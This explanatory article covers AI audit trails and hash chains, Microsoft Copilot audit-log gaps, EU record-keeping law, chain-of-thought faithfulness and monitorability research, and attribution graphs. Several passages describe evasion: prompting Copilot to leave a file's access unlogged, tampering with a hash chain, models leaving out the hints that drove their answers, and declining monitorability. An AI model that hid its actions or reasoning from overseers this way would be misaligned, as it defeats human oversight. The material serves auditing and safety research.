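Engineering logs usually record what changed but not who allowed it. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose records human decisions alongside technical events in chronological order. An *approval* permits something, such as the launch of a new model version. A *waiver* allows an exception to a rule, limited in time or scope. In an *attestation*, someone vouches that something is true, for example that the company has the right to use a dataset. Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, and the systems it covers.

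Suppose the company requires its assistants to hide documents that a newer version has replaced. Half of the purchasing policies had no dates when the assistant was due to launch, so the head of IT signed a waiver valid until 31 October 2026. On 14 September the assistant gave the wrong answer. The process record of that run shows that the old policy outranked the new one, and the waiver shows that the head of IT knew replaced policies could appear and accepted the risk.

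This should also help prevent some failures. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that higher-risk sectors could require the trail to record an approval before it records a completed deployment. A program can check that rule without analysing the model.

Ojewale and colleagues' open-source library is a proof of concept. It records training and deployment events, and managers use a command-line tool to record the reasons for their decisions. For each question and answer, the library stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview. Storing hashes protects privacy, but an investigator cannot recover a text from its hash and can only use it to confirm that a text kept elsewhere is the original. Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a trail shows the order of events but does not prove causes. It can show that the waiver came before the wrong answer, but not whether the filter would have prevented it.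 They leave to future research the question of how auditors and developers would use such a trail in practice.

### How a hash chain works

An audit trail has to reveal later changes, and the library uses a hash chain for this:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is record number *i*, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous record, and $\|$ means joining two texts end to end. *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. The first record has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" for $h_0$.

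Suppose the manager starts to worry about the extension and changes "passage not opened" to "passage opened" in record 2. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant retrieves the 2024 policy | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| 2 | Manager approves the extension (altered) | 91c3 | e07a |
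| 3 | Company signs the extension | 2a6d | d5f8 |

A program checks the log by recomputing each hash from the start. Record 1 matches, but record 2 gives e07a instead of 91c3, so the program reports a change there. If the manager had also replaced 91c3 with e07a, record 3 would not have matched, because its hash depends on the one before it.

He could, however, recompute every hash from record 2 to the end. SHA-256 needs no password, so a computer can do this in moments, and the altered log would then pass the check. He could also delete record 3, since the first two would still match each other. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This is true against someone who can rewrite the whole file only if a person outside his control has a copy of the latest hash. They mention external timestamping as an option, but it looks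 more like a necessity. The company could email the last hash to its external auditor every evening.

A hash chain can't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the interface had wrongly reported that the manager opened the passage, the chain would still protect the false entry. It can't show that the log is complete either, because an event that was never logged has no hash to check.

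### Missing entries in Microsoft's logs

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that he could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way. The gap also occurred by accident, and Korman first saw it while testing a product that relied on the log.

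Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Korman also says Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told him it did not plan to notify customers. An organisation that used Copilot before the fix may therefore have gaps in its log and not know where they are.

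The behaviour suggests that Copilot's log depended on the links in the answer rather than the files the software opened. If so, the process record was partly a copy of the source trace, and it failed when the source trace was empty. Software should write the log entry when it opens a file, whatever the answer later cites.

A second gap affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change left no log entries in late August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These included removing an agent's login requirement and switching off the recording of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent, and extracted company data as an anonymous visitor, without the changes or the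 conversations appearing in the log.

Microsoft had repaired the logging by October. In November, Knowles and her colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog found that two of the four kinds of entry had become unreliable again. Microsoft said in March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells tools for detecting this sort of tampering, but its test is easy to repeat. The researchers made each change themselves, waited a day for the entries to arrive, and searched the log for them. An organisation could do the same with its own assistant every month, for instance by asking about a harmless test file in several ways and checking that the log records each access.

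### Why a replay may give a different answer

If the auditor sends the saved prompt to the same model in 2027, she may get a different answer even though the record is accurate. One reason is that the software can pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. A seed makes the random choices repeatable in principle, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

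Rounding can change the generated text even at temperature 0. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down each time, whereas 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A busy server that processes several customers' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order than a quiet one. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice.

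Changes to the model and its inputs cause bigger differences. The vendor may have updated or withdrawn the model, the index may contain new documents, and a prompt that includes today's date will have changed. An organisation that runs its own model can keep the parameters and software, and process the request separately from others on the same type of hardware. One that rents a model can request a dated version while the vendor still offers it. Both can save the retrieved passages and tool results, and give them to the model instead of searching or calling the tools again. This also prevents a replay from placing a second order or sending another email.

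The saved output is the evidence of what the employee read, while replaying the prompt tests the system that produced it. If the auditor replays the tender question 20 times and gets "yes" 19 times, the original answer was probably typical for that prompt. If she then adds the 2026 policy to the passages and gets "no" 18 times, better retrieval would probably have prevented the error. She could conclude very little from a single replay that gave "no", and certainly not that someone had falsified the log.

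### Keeping, reading and deleting records

A single retention period will not suit all records. The tender record may matter for as long as the contract runs and the parties can sue each other. A question about sick pay supports no company decision, and the employee who asked it would probably want it deleted within weeks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. It would make sense to tie the retention period to the decision that the answer supported. An answer filed with a contract would then be kept longer, and everything else would be deleted soon.

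Personal data can turn up in almost any field. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages sent to a model and its replies are likely to contain it, and lets software filter or shorten them. A log that stores passages retrieved from confidential documents also creates a second copy of that text. An engineer who is not allowed to open the board's folder could read the copy in the log, and deleting the original file would not remove it. Access to a record should therefore be at least as restricted as access to the documents in it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording each export from the trail as a new event, so that people who inspect the records leave a trace too.

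Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions that include data it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim. This seems to conflict with a hash chain, where removing a record breaks every later link. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. If the organisation deletes the text, the chain can still be verified, and a new entry can record when and why it deleted the text.

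The hash alone may still identify someone. A six-digit employee number has only a million possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the match almost at once. The program should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text. Erasing a record this way also means that nobody can later use the chain to check what it contained.

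### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that builds its own assistant may be both. The main duties on records and explanations concern *high-risk* systems:

| Article | Whose duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
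| 13 | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output, and the instructions explain, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise; as an employer, tell workers before using the system at work |
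| 86 | Deployer | Explain to a person seriously affected by a decision what role the system played and the main elements of the decision |

These duties are looser than the table for the tender. Article 12, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires records of events that help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. It sets a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A provider could probably comply without saving document versions or what a reviewer saw. The six-month minimum is also short, since a tender record deleted at that point would be gone by mid-March 2027, possibly before the auditor asked for it.

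Most of the duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for most high-risk uses would have started six days later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it sits outside the chapter with the other duties but only concerns high-risk systems.

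Many internal assistants will remain outside these rules even then. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration, but not buying supplies from other companies. Within those areas, Article 6 exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. An assistant that finds the holiday policy for an HR officer would probably be exempt.

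The classification depends on how a system is used, so the same software can become high-risk. If the HR department starts using the purchasing assistant to rank job applicants, that use falls within an area listed in Annex III, and the exemption is not available to a system that profiles people. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. A process record that includes the queries may be the company's only way to notice this change.

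The GDPR already applies, however the AI Act classifies a system. When a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

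The tender falls outside this ruling because the manager made the decision and it concerned a supplier's contract. An assistant that rejects job applicants without human involvement would fall within it. The company could use a saved process record to rerun an application with one detail changed and report whether the result differed. An explanation that the model writes afterwards is much easier to produce, but the court's word "actually" makes it risky to rely on one that merely sounds right.

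## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An employee who doubts a "yes" may therefore be able to read how the model apparently got there. For the tender, the text might include the €40,000, the limit of €50,000, a few possible exceptions and the conclusion that no tender is necessary. But the model generates this text in the same way as the answer, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. It may therefore not provide the internal trace that a process record lacks, even though it looks like one.

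A model's written reasoning can be part of the computation that produces its answer. A language model consists of layers, and the calculation for each token normally passes through them once, in a fixed order. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one during that pass, but if the model writes the result down, the early layers can use it in the next pass. For example, to multiply 347 by 286, a model can write the partial products 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, then add them to get 99,242. If someone changed one of the partial products, the total would probably change too, because the model uses its own text as working memory.

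The text can also be a justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway. A model that has to reason about the capital of Germany may write a paragraph about reunification before naming Berlin, but its answer would be the same without that paragraph. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, credit Emmons and colleagues with this distinction between chain of thought as computation and as rationalisation. One text can contain both, and a reader may not be able to tell them apart. The tender question only requires comparing two numbers, so the model could easily have reached "yes" before writing any reasoning.

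### Hints that change the answer

Nobody knows in advance what causes a model's answer to an ordinary question, so researchers introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

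Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their hints was to make (A) the correct option in every example question. Models followed this pattern on new questions and gave reasons that had nothing to do with it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test whether models trained to reason at length mention the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no reason for extra trust. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

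Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without the same six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate of any model, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Among the hint types, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

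These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young reports that three automatic methods produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints about a professor's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

How often a model mentions a hint can also depend on whether the hint helps or harms its answer. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The test covered only one model and only puzzles, but a good passage from a company's files is more like a helpful hint than a misleading one. Tests with misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model mentions the passages that helped it.

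### What the final answer leaves out

Models that reason at length produce a thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong option that a hint suggested. A program searched both texts for keywords, such as "professor", "expert" or "authority" when the hint was about a professor's opinion.

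| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the thinking text | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No keyword in the thinking text | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the thinking text contained a keyword for the hint but the answer did not. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best score in *Lie to Me*, where a judge looked at its full reasoning, yet the keyword was missing from the answer in 92.5% of its cases here. How open such a model seems about its influences therefore depends on whether people read its thinking text or only its answer.

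Keywords are weak evidence that a model acknowledged a hint's influence. For hints about a professor, at least one keyword appeared in the thinking text in about 97% of cases, but the judge in *Lie to Me* counted only 53.9% as acknowledging the hint's influence. This is probably because a sentence such as "the professor prefers B, but I should work it out" mentions the hint without presenting it as the cause of the answer. Some keywords for other hints, like "source" and "pattern", are ordinary words that may appear by chance in thousands of tokens of thinking text. They are less likely to appear by chance in a short answer, and this difference probably inflates the 55.4%.

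Young suspects that the gap is a side effect of training. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a model may learn to leave the hint out of the answer, where it might look suspicious, while still using it in the thinking text. The study did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a company that stores only the answer would lose most of the evidence that something odd had influenced it.

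### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young also describes, cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. This works like changing the limit in a cited policy, except that the change is in the model's own text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way. Lanham and colleagues found that the answer depended strongly on the text in some tasks and much less in others.

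It is unclear whether larger models depend more or less on their written reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite the Lanham study as evidence that reasoning may be less faithful in larger models, but *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of their post-training.

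A step's influence on the answer also depends on its position. Young reports that Ye and colleagues (2026) found that tokens in roughly the last fifth of the reasoning had less and less influence on the answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) examined activations inside models and likewise found that the models often settled on an answer early and kept writing. The end of a long reasoning text is therefore probably a poor place to look for the cause of the answer, even though it may read most like a conclusion.

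A weakness of these tests is that the model would not have written the corrupted text itself. It may correct the planted mistake or recover the missing information from a later sentence, so an unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the model did not use its original reasoning.

### Through the text or around it

A hint can influence an answer through the reasoning or bypass it. Researchers can separate the two by combining a prompt with reasoning that the model wrote for a different prompt. Let *P*(*h*, *z*) be the probability of the hinted answer. Here *h* is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and *z* is 1 if the model wrote the reasoning after seeing the hint and 0 if it didn't. Then:

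$$\text{total effect} = P(1,1) - P(0,0)$$

$$\text{effect through the text} = P(0,1) - P(0,0)$$

$$\text{effect around the text} = P(1,0) - P(0,0)$$

Suppose the model chooses B 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one, a difference of 60 points. If it is given the reasoning it wrote with the hint, but in a prompt without the hint, and chooses B 65% of the time, the text alone accounts for 45 of those points. If it is given the reasoning it wrote without the hint, but in a prompt with the hint, and chooses B 30% of the time, the hint has a 10-point effect that does not pass through the text. The two effects need not add up to 60 points, because the hint and the text can reinforce each other.

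Zaman and Srivastava use this sort of analysis in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL 2026) to challenge the hint tests. They found that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, a remark about a professor might lead a model to consider option B first and find arguments for it. The model would then use those arguments to reach its answer, although the text never mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything that happens in a model. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful according to other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they could write more.

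This is a good reply to the claim that unmentioned hints prove the written reasoning plays no part in reaching the answer. It is less helpful to someone investigating a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant retrieved a manager's old email that said "we never tender extensions", and the email led it to read the purchasing policy generously. The written reasoning discusses only the policy. Even if the model used every sentence of that reasoning, the investigator would look for the problem in the policy and miss the email.

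### Measuring the importance of a single step

Du and colleagues avoid both planted hints and corrupted text. In September 2026 they proposed measuring a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of the final answer. Let *s* be the prompt with all the reasoning so far, and *a* the next step. *V*(*s*) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer if it continues from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability after step *a*. The difference is the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

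$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The software can't read these probabilities off the model, because they depend on everything the model might still write. It estimates them by resampling. It cuts the text before the step, lets the model continue *N* times, and counts how often it arrives at the original answer:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if continuation *i* ends in the original answer and 0 otherwise. To estimate *Q*, the software repeats this with the step included. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations at each point.

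In one example, a model wrote hundreds of steps while working on a competition geometry problem. Step 220 was "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Step 305 was "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Both look like routine self-checking, but step 220 did not change the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while step 305 raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The model had given a point's coordinate the wrong sign, and step 305 led it to find the mistake.

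With 50 continuations, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a text with hundreds of steps will contain some apparent jumps that are only noise. Du and colleagues therefore looked for steps where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step *consequential* if there was at least a 95% chance that the change was larger than 10 percentage points.

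The study tested small Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 180 maths problems, with ten responses to each. Few steps were consequential. The share was about 2% for the smallest model with thinking mode off, and lower with it on. In correct responses, the consequential steps were often those where the model expressed doubt or checked itself, while in wrong ones it was most often the step that stated the final answer. The model often seems to have made up the wrong answer at the end instead of reasoning its way to it.

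Du and colleagues also took 100 stories in which the narrator had, by broad agreement, behaved badly, and added a hint that the narrator was not in the wrong. The model judged the narrator not in the wrong 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. Of the responses without the hint, 58% contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those with it. In most hinted responses, the outcome was nearly certain from the start, and no single step changed it, including any step that mentioned the hint.

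A step can be necessary even if its advantage is zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model solves no matter where it resumes. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have worked out that part anyway. The same caution applies to their claim that larger models and thinking mode mostly help by "effectively" solving more problems before the response begins. The probability at the start includes the reasoning the model has yet to write, so resampling cannot show whether a high value means that the model already has the answer or that it reliably reaches the answer by writing.

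### Can a reader find the important steps?

An auditor with 300 steps of reasoning can't resample each one 50 times, so she would have to rely on their text. Du and colleagues tested how well this works by asking four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate each step from the text alone. They also trained versions of these models, called critics, on examples with known advantages.

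They scored both with PR-AUC, which is high when the truly consequential steps come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.02 here. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the labels come from a limited number of samples, so Du and colleagues used one half of the samples to predict labels from the other half and treated the result as a ceiling. The best judge without special training scored nine times below the ceiling. The critics did better, as these results on new problems from the datasets they had trained on show:

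| | Response ended wrongly | Response ended correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Approximate ceiling | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Approximate ceiling | 61% | 72% |

For responses that reached a wrong answer, the critics' first few picks were nearly as good as possible. Some of this success may come from picking the step that states the answer, which is easy to recognise and often consequential in these responses. For correct responses, most of the steps they picked made no difference. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text contains little information about which steps matter. All the responses came from small models solving maths problems, and a much stronger critic might find more in the text. Still, a reviewer who highlights a key step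 in a model's written reasoning should not be confident that the model's answer depended on it.

A reader can also misjudge whether the reasoning is sound, even if the text describes the computation perfectly. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B analyse code for security flaws. Three OpenAI models then gave each analysis one of three labels, based on the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They chose the right label in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B wrote that null characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges wrongly accepted this, although the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character.

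For this reason, Li and colleagues separate faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning or answer. In their second experiment, an automatic monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. A simple rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. A vendor that advertises successful monitoring of its model's reasoning should therefore be able to say how well the same monitor does without the reasoning.

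### Why hard tasks need the text more

The layered structure of a model gives a reason to trust its written reasoning more on difficult problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning. A model of the usual design has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. The answer then depends on that text, although the words may not mean what a reader thinks they mean.

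Several experiments fit this argument. Du and colleagues found that responses to the difficult AIME competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while responses to easier problem sets did so less often. They also cite findings by Emmons and colleagues and by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

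METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) is partly a reply to the hint tests. A model can follow a professor's opinion without mentioning it, because doing so takes no reasoning, but it can't so easily leave out the work of interpreting a complicated clue. METR also argues that reasoning can be informative even when it is not a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. If the assistant's reasoning about the tender mentions only the €50,000 limit, this is a useful sign that it missed the 2026 policy, even if its answer was already fixed as "yes" before it began to write.

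In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured something similar at OpenAI with 13 evaluations. Their score multiplies the share of problem cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. They found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

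Many questions put to an organisation's assistant are lookups, such as the spending limit or the length of parental leave. A capable model needs little or no written reasoning to answer these, so any reasoning it writes deserves less weight than when it compares six bids against twenty criteria. Lookup answers are also easier to check, because a reader can go directly to the cited passage and ignore the reasoning.

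### Newer models may write less of it down

The argument from difficulty depends on what a model can do without writing, and that is changing. After OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Pachocki and Korbak had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored.

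In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and controllability, which is how far a model can deliberately reshape its reasoning text. OpenAI had already studied controllability in March.

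| Stage of development | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models with lower perplexity reason better without written text |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text from other models | Can increase controllability |

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token on average, with lower values being better. Developers have worked for years to lower it because models with lower perplexity tend to be better at almost everything else. If a model with lower perplexity can solve a problem within its layers, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning, and more of what users read could be justification for an answer it had already reached. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, they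 will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Neither measure directly shows that the text has become less faithful. Инк reports that the researchers treat both measures as indirect signs of risk, and that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use the written reasoning when it produces it.

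It is also unclear how much of the change developers could avoid. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that in September OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capability and not to its architecture, including its recurrent depth, a design that sends the calculation through the same layers more than once. The November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. Both statements can be true if the changes in Astra had little effect, but design choices evidently matter to some extent.

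Training may also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own answer, without needing labelled examples or a monitor. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance because training had compressed it. The reasoning may still not describe the computation that produced the answer, since a good justification also makes the answer easy to predict. Bakker and Anwar say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that only looks easy to monitor.

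A simpler option is to use a model that writes out more of its reasoning. Инк describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation. A company could reserve such a model for decisions whose reasoning it expects to need later, provided it can access the reasoning text.

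### Raw reasoning and summaries

A company that runs an open-weight model receives the raw reasoning and can store it in the process record. Customers of the large closed models usually don't receive it. According to their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI and Google withheld the raw text and provided a summary only if the customer requested one. Anthropic returned the full text for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but generally only a summary for the Claude 4 models. Vendors change these terms from one model to the next, so a company has to check the documentation for the version it uses.

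A summary of the model's reasoning is itself generated text, so it takes the reader a step further from the computation. Li and colleagues point out that it may drop hesitation, abandoned attempts and corrections, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this on real summaries. In the geometry example, a summary might record only that the model checked its work and found the answer, leaving out the remark that led to the correction and the model's 52% chance of reaching that answer beforehand.

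The summariser also has to choose which steps to keep, based mainly on the text. Du and colleagues' judges had the same information and were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, especially when the final answer was correct. A summary will probably favour the steps that sound important. If the process record has a "reasoning" field, it should indicate whether the text is raw or a summary, because a later auditor could not tell by reading it.

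## Can an answer be traced inside the model?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can examine its computation directly instead of relying on its written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token after each of its 32 layers. Nobody can understand these numbers in their raw form, so tracing an answer inside the model requires turning them into steps that a person can follow and showing that the model took those steps.

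### From activations to features

Many of a model's neurons, the small units that each compute one activation, respond to several unrelated things, so a single neuron is often hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that often correspond to a single concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". They label a feature by reading texts in which it is active. The labels are rough. For example, one feature labelled "Texas" responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas.

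Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, extract features with an extra network, the cross-layer transcoder. It learns to imitate the parts of each layer that process information at one token's position. (The other parts, the attention heads, move information between positions.)

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

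Here **x** is the model's state at layer *ℓ*, **a** lists how active each feature is, and **ŷ** is an approximation of the original layer's output. JumpReLU sets weak values to zero. Training reduces the difference between **ŷ** and the real output, and penalises having many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred were typically active at any token.

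### How an attribution graph works

Swapping the transcoder in for the original parts produces a replacement model made largely of features that people can label. In a test that left out the easy predictions, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

An imitation whose output differs from the original model's would be useless for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which make up the difference between the imitation and the original at every step, and copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version then produces exactly the original's output, but it may compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

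The next step is to calculate how much each active feature *s* contributed to each later feature *t*:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Feature *s* contributes its activity times the strength of its connection to feature *t*, and all contributions to *t* add up to its input. For example, if "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2. If "capital" contributes 3 and nothing else contributes, "Texas" accounts for 40% of the input to "say Austin".

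These contributions are drawn as arrows between features to form an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, and a researcher groups those with similar meanings by hand.

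The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by intervening in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although Texas appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a shortcut.

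### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. It used two paths at once.

| Path | Steps in the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave. The last-digit path uses features that work like a memorised table of one-digit sums.

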